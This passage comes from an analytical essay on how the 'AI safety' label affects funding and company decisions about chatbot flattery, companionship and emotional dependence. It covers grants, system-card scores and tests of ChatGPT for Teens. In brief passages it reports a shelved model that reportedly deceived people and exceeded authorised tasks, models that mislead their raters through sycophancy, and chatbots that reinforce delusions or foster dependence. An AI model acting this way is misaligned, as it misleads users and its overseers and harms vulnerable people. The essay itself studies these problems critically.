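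Ahmed and colleagues described one community and did not measure how much grants change what researchers choose to study. Their account gives a reason to expect the label to attract money, but the grant programmes only partly support that expectation.

### Which funders name these harms

Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, which closed in April 2025, is the clearest sign that the label has a limited effect on funding. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million, and prioritized 21 research areas. Flattery, companions and emotional dependence do not appear in its summaries of those areas. The closest area is "reward hacking of human oversight", in which a model gets undeserved scores by misleading its human raters.

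The call cites Cotra, who described this danger in 2021. A study of how sycophantic models mislead their evaluators could therefore have qualified, but a study of whether flattery makes people less willing to apologise to a friend would have been a poor fit. The funder's separate call for policy research covered only catastrophic risks, according to a summary of *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP*.

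In 2024, what was then called the UK AI Safety Institute took a broader view. Its *Systemic AI safety fast grants* were for research on the social systems and infrastructure around AI. The programme started with £4 million, due to rise to £8.5 million, and offered up to £200,000 per project (Computer Weekly, *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*). The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public research council, was a partner.

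The AI Security Institute excluded work on the models themselves, so retraining a chatbot to flatter less would have been out of scope. Its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* did include over-reliance, by which it meant that many users or infrastructure companies might act on wrong outputs, or be unprepared if an AI system suddenly became unavailable. A bank that cannot operate without its AI fits this description better than a lonely person who misses a companion. Granted AI reports that the roughly 20 funded projects covered "user interactions with AI models", among other subjects, but that phrase could describe almost any study of chatbot users.

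The institute went further in November 2025, when it funded a study of companion apps by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin. Trinity College Dublin's *Researchers at Trinity’s AI Accountability Lab secure major UK grant* (2025) lists three questions for the project: how the apps use deceptive design, how their conversations encourage emotional dependency, and what they do with people's data. The lab's count of dark patterns, described earlier, addresses the first question.

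With the Dublin grant, a government institute concerned with AI security paid an accountability lab to study consent and the "monetisation of relationships", which OpenAI's test of emotional reliance does not cover. This counts against the view that the safety label pushes ethical questions aside. It also counts against the view that the word "safety" was needed to attract the money, since the institute had dropped it from its name nine months earlier.

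Among the companies, Anthropic comes closest to naming these harms. Its *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* accompanies a $5 million programme for tests of how AI affects its users. When Anthropic announced the programme, it gave the example of a user who "begins to seek companionship from a model". According to a GrantExec listing, an earlier Anthropic call for evaluations concentrated on cyberattacks, weapons, autonomous models and social manipulation, along with scientific skills and broader effects on society.

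OpenAI has announced more programmes but defined most of them by the people they concern, such as teenagers or people in distress. The table compares its main grants with the others.

| Funder | Date | Amount | Eligible research | Flattery, companionship or dependence named? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute, systemic safety | 2024 | £4 million, rising to £8.5 million | Risks to social systems and infrastructure | Over-reliance, but not emotional dependence |
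| Open Philanthropy | Early 2025 | About $40 million | 21 technical areas | No; nearest is models that trick their raters |
| UK institute, Dublin study | November 2025 | No figure announced | Design of companion apps | Companionship and emotional dependency |
| OpenAI, mental health | December 2025 | Up to $2 million | AI and mental health | None in its nine example topics |
| UK institute, Alignment Project | March 2026 | £27 million | Alignment, from mathematics to cognitive science | None in the listed fields |
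| Anthropic, wellbeing | 2026 | $5 million | Tests of effects on users | Companionship |
| OpenAI, teenagers | September 2026 | $5 million | How AI affects people aged 13 to 17 | Not in the stated aim |
| OpenAI, children's research network | November 2026 | $2 million | Tools for measuring risks and benefits | No |

The Alignment Project chose 60 teams from more than 800 applications (Griffin, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Teams*). Some of them may study sycophancy, which has been an alignment problem from the start, even though the list of disciplines doesn't mention it. OpenAI also left room for related work. Its nine topics include how a chatbot should talk to teenagers and how it should support someone who is grieving, and it accepted proposals on others.

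### What company money pays for

The mental health grants show how a funder's needs can shape research. OpenAI (2025) ran the programme through its "safety systems organization" and offered between $5,000 and $100,000 per project. A panel of internal researchers and experts chose the winners. *Funding grants for new research into AI and mental health* (2025) asked for clear products such as datasets, tests and scoring guides, or for insights that could inform the company's safety work.

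This favours research on what chatbots write. Scoring replies to a few hundred prompts costs far less than following people for months. Paying 2,000 participants $50 each would use up the largest grant before anyone had analysed the results.

OpenAI received more than 1,000 applications for $2 million in grants, which would cover only 20 grants of the maximum size, or more if they were smaller. The response suggests that many researchers wanted to work on the subject but lacked funding, though a call from a famous company will also attract people who would otherwise have studied something else.

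An opinion piece published by UC Riverside (2025) called the programme "grantwashing", meaning that a company spends a trivial sum on research while withholding the information that would make the research useful. It noted that the pledge came a week after OpenAI's lawyers had denied that the company was to blame for a Californian teenager's death. The complaint about information is the stronger one, because OpenAI's terms offered money without mentioning access to user conversations.

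The sums have since grown. OpenAI's *Funding grants for new research into AI and teen development* (2026) committed $5 million, with awards of up to $1 million, enough for a long study of many teenagers. Reviewers were to credit applicants for "independence and credibility", meaning the ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not those findings favour AI companies. SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026) welcomed the research questions but objected to the timing. OpenAI had begun releasing ChatGPT for Teens on 18 August, three weeks before applications opened, and promised decisions by 13 November. Researchers who won grants would therefore start too late to measure how teenagers were doing before the release.

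In November 2026, OpenAI gave $2 million to an international research network on children and AI, under a charter with firmer protections. According to OpenAI's *Supporting research on AI and children’s safety*, research teams keep control of their conclusions and will publish negative or inconclusive results. These terms protect a study once it has begun, but they do not oblige a company to fund another if the findings make it look bad.

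### New money and relabelled money

A "safety" grant increases total funding for research on interpersonal harms from chatbots only if the work would otherwise have gone unfunded. The funding is merely relabelled if a company or government would have paid for similar work under the heading of mental health, child welfare or human-computer interaction.

OpenAI's mental health grants were only partly new, because they paid outside researchers through a new programme but OpenAI had already studied emotional attachment with MIT. OpenAI described the grants as part of its "broader safety investments" and did not say whether its total safety budget had grown. Anthropic's programme looks more like an expansion into new topics, because its earlier call had concentrated on dangerous capabilities, though this does not show whether its overall budget grew.

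Google's $100,000 gift in December 2026 is harder to classify. It supports a project on "AI chatbot safety" by researchers in human-centred design and law (University of Washington, *UW Researchers Collaborate on AI Chatbot Safety*, 2026) and a team at Carnegie Mellon. Design researchers studied people's relationships with machines long before the label changed, so the same project might have been funded under another name.

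Some youth funding pays for services as well as research. OpenAI's programme for Europe, the Middle East and Africa was worth €500,000, according to Opportunities for Youth (2026). The recipients OpenAI named include a French charity that teaches digital literacy and a Ukrainian foundation studying how teenagers in countries affected by conflict use AI for mental health support. Counting the whole sum as research on chatbot harm would therefore overstate the funding for that research.

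The programmes from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google total about $14 million plus the €500,000, counting both pledges and money already awarded. That total is an upper limit on their funding for research on flattery, companionship and dependence. The real figure is probably much lower, because all of the larger programmes cover wider subjects.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, has far more to spend. Its priorities include life sciences and "AI resilience", and the second is broad enough to include chatbot harm. Its largest recent announcements were for other work. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, described more than $125 million in grants for scientific data. *Supporting Communities* (OpenAI Foundation, 2026) announced $50 million for 163 nonprofits working in community services, the arts and local journalism. Even if the foundation did fund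 research on dependence, the money would not be independent of OpenAI in the way a government grant is.

### Groups founded over catastrophe

Some organisations that worry about catastrophic AI have begun campaigning against chatbot harm to children. The Future of Life Institute, best known for its 2023 letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, was a partner in the first conference of the AI Psychological Research Coalition in October 2026. SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026) quotes Dalia Hashad, who leads the institute's work with US states, as saying, "We are in a public health emergency." She added that even the companies did not understand the psychological damage their products could cause.

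The conference, at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, put academics into working groups with campaigners, journalists and funders. Ahmed and colleagues might expect a new research community to form this way. One of the organisers, the psychologist Mitch Prinstein, had surveyed more than 2,000 middle-school pupils in one state. More than half used chatbots, and two to four children in a typical classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. A stated preference does not yet amount to dependence, but the survey gives researchers a reason to follow these children over time.

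Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that also campaigns for rules on frontier AI, wants Congress to impose a "duty of care" toward minors, which would require companies to take precautions against reasonably foreseeable harm, including emotional dependency. Allie Maloney argued in the group's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026) that companies can quietly abandon voluntary promises and that they profit when children keep talking to their chatbots. She also warned that even if one company behaves well, teenagers may move to apps with fewer safeguards.

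A sceptic could see coalition politics in this. Child safety has bipartisan support, as the recent state laws showed. Maloney's proposal combines safety tests, published results and liability in court, similar to what advocates of frontier regulation propose. A law passed for children could create habits and institutions that later apply to more dangerous systems. On this view, "AI safety" would be the kind of boundary object that Wang described in Tech Policy Press, shared by parents' groups and extinction-risk groups.

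This reading is plausible, but it does not show that the concern is insincere. Someone who thinks companies release systems they do not understand has the same reason to worry about a child's companion chatbot as about a future superintelligence. The groups' budgets would be better evidence than their motives. Supporters of a narrow meaning of safety would have grounds to complain if these groups moved staff from work on catastrophic risk to work on children, but the older work would stay intact if the children's cause brought in new donors.

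Companies have formed their own alliances around the same label. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership* (2026) called for an international AI Safety Institute dedicated to young people. If governments created one without company money, it could fund researchers independently of the companies. Maloney's proposal would use company money, but Congress would require safety evaluations for minors, so a company could not cancel them by ending a grant programme.

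## What the label changes in companies' decisions

OpenAI promised in May 2025 that a chatbot's behaviour could block its launch. It has since held back a model over alignment tests, but no major developer has announced holding one back over emotional reliance alone. Companies have changed their products to discourage attachment, though mostly for teenagers.

A company gives up little by publishing a test score, so the score is weak evidence that its priorities have changed. Stronger evidence would be a decision that requires a sacrifice, such as delaying a release, withdrawing a popular feature, moving staff or money from other work, or accepting that people will use the product less.

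### A release with weaker scores

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT with two versions of a newer model, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna. The system card, *GPT-5.6* (2026), reports a harder test of emotional reliance than the October 2025 test, which graded only a single reply. In the newer test, a simulated user responds to the chatbot, and OpenAI checks every reply the chatbot gives. For instance, if the chatbot suggested that the woman with the café plan see her friend, she could insist that only the chatbot understands her.

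The table gives the share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies in these simulated conversations.

| Subject | GPT-5.5 Instant (June version) | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reliance | 98.9% | 96.1% | 96.5% |
| Mental health | 99.1% | 98.1% | 97.7% |
| Self-harm | 96.7% | 90.1% | 91.1% |

Sol's rate of unacceptable replies about self-harm rose from 3.3% to 9.9%, and OpenAI acknowledged that this increase was statistically significant. Its rate for emotional reliance rose from 1.1% to 3.9%, a slightly larger relative increase, but OpenAI described the models as largely comparable in that category.

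These percentages are for single replies. If each of 20 replies had an independent 3.9% chance of breaking the rules, 55% of conversations would contain at least one bad reply, compared with 20% at the old rate. The real difference is probably smaller, because bad replies tend to cluster in the same conversations. OpenAI also deliberately made the conversations difficult, so neither figure describes ordinary use.

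OpenAI released both models. It said that undesirable replies had not increased on any of the three subjects when it tried the models with real users, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. This defence is reasonable, because OpenAI had tested the models without the extra safeguards used in ChatGPT, and Sol still did better on self-harm than the May version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 85.2%.

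However, a live trial can easily miss rare failures. Suppose OpenAI gave the old model to 100,000 people for a week and the new one to another 100,000. By the company's own estimate, about 150 people in each group would show explicit signs of suicidal planning. If the old model mishandled 5% of their conversations and the new one 10%, OpenAI would see about 7 failures in one group and 15 in the other, a difference that could be chance. (Only the rate of suicidal planning comes from OpenAI.)

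Still, this trial was a much better safety check than the one before the April 2025 GPT-4o update, because it tested for undesirable replies rather than signs that users liked the model.

OpenAI's response also depended on the type of harm. Sol had become significantly worse at avoiding disallowed sexual content, and OpenAI pointed to an additional filter in ChatGPT. For self-harm, it promised more monitoring. OpenAI wrote that its tests ensure a model meets its "safety bar", but did not say what score in any of these categories would have stopped the launch.

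### The first tests for teenagers

The August card also introduced separate tests for users under 18, for whom OpenAI has stricter rules on emotional reliance. In the emotional reliance tests, Sol scored 92.1%, Luna 92.7%, and the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant 93.7%. OpenAI called the models' overall performance broadly comparable and reported no statistically significant differences.

That is surprising, because Sol's score on eating disorders had risen from 63.5% to 80.8%. If a gain of 17 points was not significant, the test must have been small, with roughly 50 conversations or fewer for each model (by the usual formula for comparing two independent percentages). With 50 conversations, a score for emotional reliance would have to fall by about 13 points to be significant. OpenAI did not publish the number of conversations with the scores, and it may have meant its statement to cover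 only some of the categories. A release gate that blocks only significant declines needs a large test, or small declines will pass every time.

OpenAI kept the under-18 tests in later system cards, including *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (7 October 2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (26 October 2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra. The tests have therefore become a routine part of its releases.

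The pace of those releases limits what such tests can cover. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists an update to Luna on 29 October, 22 days after the previous one. The month-long trials of attachment described earlier would not have finished in that time. OpenAI can grade thousands of replies between versions, but it would have to release models more slowly to find out whether a version had damaged users' friendships.

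### The release OpenAI stopped

Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported on 28 September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to the tasks they had authorised.

In May 2025, OpenAI had named deception as one of the behaviours that could block a launch. This is the clearest case of the company keeping that promise, because it gave up a planned release date over how a model behaved and not only over what the model could do.

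Companies have good reason to be stricter about deception than about emotional reliance. A model that deceives its developers makes every other test less trustworthy, and one that exceeds its instructions could do serious damage when it works on its own. A decline of two or three points on a difficult test of attachment does not have comparable consequences.

OpenAI also gives much more attention to alignment than to interpersonal harms. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for the model released on 3 September, has about 23 pages on alignment and about 28 on how well people can monitor the model, but less than one on simulated mental health conversations and about two on tests for under-18 users. The UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research contributed outside tests of alignment, while the contents list shows no outside evaluation in the parts on teenagers or mental health. Page counts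 are a crude measure, since a test of deception takes longer to explain, but few readers would conclude from this card that emotional reliance was a main concern.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes how the company contains models during research, tests their alignment when staff begin to use them, and guards against misuse and misalignment after release. In it, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases. The company accepted these delays for the sake of frontier safety, so they do not show that product safety has become a higher priority.

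How a company classifies a harm within safety therefore seems to matter more than whether it calls the harm a safety problem. In its recent system cards, OpenAI puts tests for deceptive behaviour towards users under "Alignment" and tests for emotional reliance under other headings. Of these headings, only "Alignment" has covered a problem that stopped a release. If OpenAI accepted the argument that dependence is an alignment failure, it might take a poor score on emotional reliance more seriously, though it could also continue to rank alignment failures by how much harm they do.

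### Better replies in a crisis

Since 2025, chatbots have improved most clearly in how they respond to people in obvious crisis. Transluce compared 77 model versions released between May 2024 and July 2026. It used 157 simulated users, many designed as difficult cases, and automated judges scored the conversations for 14 behaviours. More than 30 clinical experts helped define the behaviours. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis, and the other seven are more exploratory.

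The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2% to 36% of the simulated conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. Newer models almost never endorsed suicide, and they more often helped users reach other people for support. Some still helped with creative writing about suicide when details suggested the user was writing about themselves.

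Transluce could access the older models only through the developer interface, which may lack safeguards that ordinary users had at the time. When it compared current models, it found the consumer apps generally no safer than the developer versions, apart from banners listing sources of help, so any missing safeguards probably matter little for most behaviours.

This is good evidence that developers have changed their models, and it comes from an organisation that does not sell them. But the simulated users had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, so the results show little about dependence in someone who is not in crisis, such as the woman who gradually stops seeing her friend. The closest finding, about connecting users with human support, also concerns people who urgently need help.

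OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them when a later conversation raises a serious concern. In tests that OpenAI designed to be challenging, GPT-5.5 Instant's safe responses across several conversations improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others.

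Such notes would work fairly well for dependence, because isolation also develops across conversations that each look harmless. But OpenAI limited them to self-harm and harm to others, and said it might use similar methods next in biology and cybersecurity. Privacy is a reason not to extend the notes to dependence, because they would then record the loneliness and friendships of many people who are not in danger. Notes about suicidal planning would cover only the small number of people who are at risk.

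Users also had no meaningful preference between ordinary replies written with the notes and without them, so the notes did little to hurt OpenAI's popularity. A measure that discouraged attachment would be a harder test of the company's priorities, because some users would notice it and object.

### ChatGPT for Teens

On 18 August 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Teens, a set of instructions, filters and features that ChatGPT turns on for accounts that appear to belong to people aged 13 to 17. The rules forbid the chatbot from encouraging emotional dependence or suggesting that it has feelings for the user. The chatbot also reminds teenagers to take breaks, and parents can block access at set times.

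The Youth AI Safety Institute, Common Sense Media's research arm, tested whether this worked. It ran its prompts on ChatGPT in July and early August and repeated them after the launch, using more than 4,000 prompts. *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated on 7 October, rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. ChatGPT reliably refused explicit sexual roleplay, but it still talked like a friend when teenagers treated it like a person. It also failed to refer users in crisis to help in more than a quarter of the cases where it should have.

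Alerts to parents often failed too. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes writing about harming herself without triggering one. Even an hour of such conversation on a new account produced no alert. The institute received alerts only on accounts that already had weeks of sensitive conversations. Accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even after testers wrote that they were 13.

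The institute concluded that some protections had become worse with the teen version. Its comparison doesn't fully establish that the teen version was responsible, because OpenAI also switched the underlying model to GPT-5.6 on 6 August, after most of the first round of tests and before the second. Part of the decline may have come from the new model, which had done worse than its predecessor on self-harm in OpenAI's own tests. The cause matters for judging whether the new settings helped, though not for a parent deciding whether to trust the product.

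Some of the institute's money comes from companies whose products it assesses. The institute says these companies have no control over its findings, and the harshness of this finding is some reason to believe that.

The Youth AI Safety Institute published a threshold of the kind missing from OpenAI's system cards. It expects a score of at least 95% on each of five severe harms, and ChatGPT fell short on three. But the institute could only ask OpenAI to stop marketing the product and keep teenagers off ChatGPT. At the end of October, OpenAI instead announced tighter limits on weapons information for teenagers.

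### Promises, withdrawals and engagement

The table separates what companies have done from what they have said they will do. It leaves out most changes to tests.

| Date | Company | Decision or promise | Carried out? | About attachment? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Character.AI | End open-ended chats for under-18s | Yes | Partly |
| December 2025 | OpenAI | Put teenagers' safety first | A general promise, with new written rules | Partly |
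| February 2026 | OpenAI | Remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT | Yes | Not according to OpenAI |
| May 2026 | OpenAI | Keep notes on warning signs across conversations | Yes | No |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Launch ChatGPT for Teens | Yes, with faults | Partly |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | No |
| October 2026 | OpenAI | Publish a Community Safety Report | Promised for 2027 | Not specifically |

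*Under Pressure, OpenAI Expands Teen Safety Protections in ChatGPT* (Curry, 2025) is the source for the December 2025 promise, and *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) is the source for the planned report.

Character.AI made the most expensive of these decisions for users' sake when it withdrew its main product, conversation with its characters, from an entire age group. Meta took a smaller step in January 2026, when it announced a pause in teenagers' access to its AI characters. Lawsuits and new laws explain all the measures on teenagers at least as well as a change of priorities does. The two explanations are hard to separate because a company that fears a lawsuit will also call its response safety. Not every company moved in this direction. In July 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI had added Ani, a flirtatious animated companion, to its chatbot app.

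The evidence that the label changes companies' decisions is weaker for adults. In February 2026, OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model users had become most visibly attached to. The company explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Removing it therefore gave up very little engagement, so the decision is weak evidence that OpenAI wanted to discourage dependence.

OpenAI's plans for adults were also inconsistent. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults from December, though the company later postponed this. The same day, OpenAI introduced a council of eight experts on wellbeing but said it remained responsible for its own decisions, so the council could advise against a romantic chatbot but not prevent one.

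In the same month that OpenAI made emotional reliance a standard test, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the company faced the greatest competitive pressure it had ever seen, according to the New York Times investigation mentioned earlier. He said the newer, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. An accompanying memo included a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A target for daily users is less worrying than a target for hours of use, since someone can open ChatGPT every day for a recipe. But it still gives the product team a reason to resist changes that make people less likely to come back.

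*OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you* (Elgan, 2026) argues that the teen version proves OpenAI can switch off harmful features and keeps them for adults because they are profitable. Tests by Common Sense Media weaken the claim that OpenAI can switch them off, because ChatGPT went on talking like a friend after OpenAI had told it not to. Profit may be why OpenAI keeps these features for adults, but many adults want a warm chatbot, and the evidence that warmth harms them is mixed. OpenAI could respect that preference and still take a costly step for adults, such as accepting a fall in daily use among the small group who show signs of heavy attachment, but it has not announced such a step.
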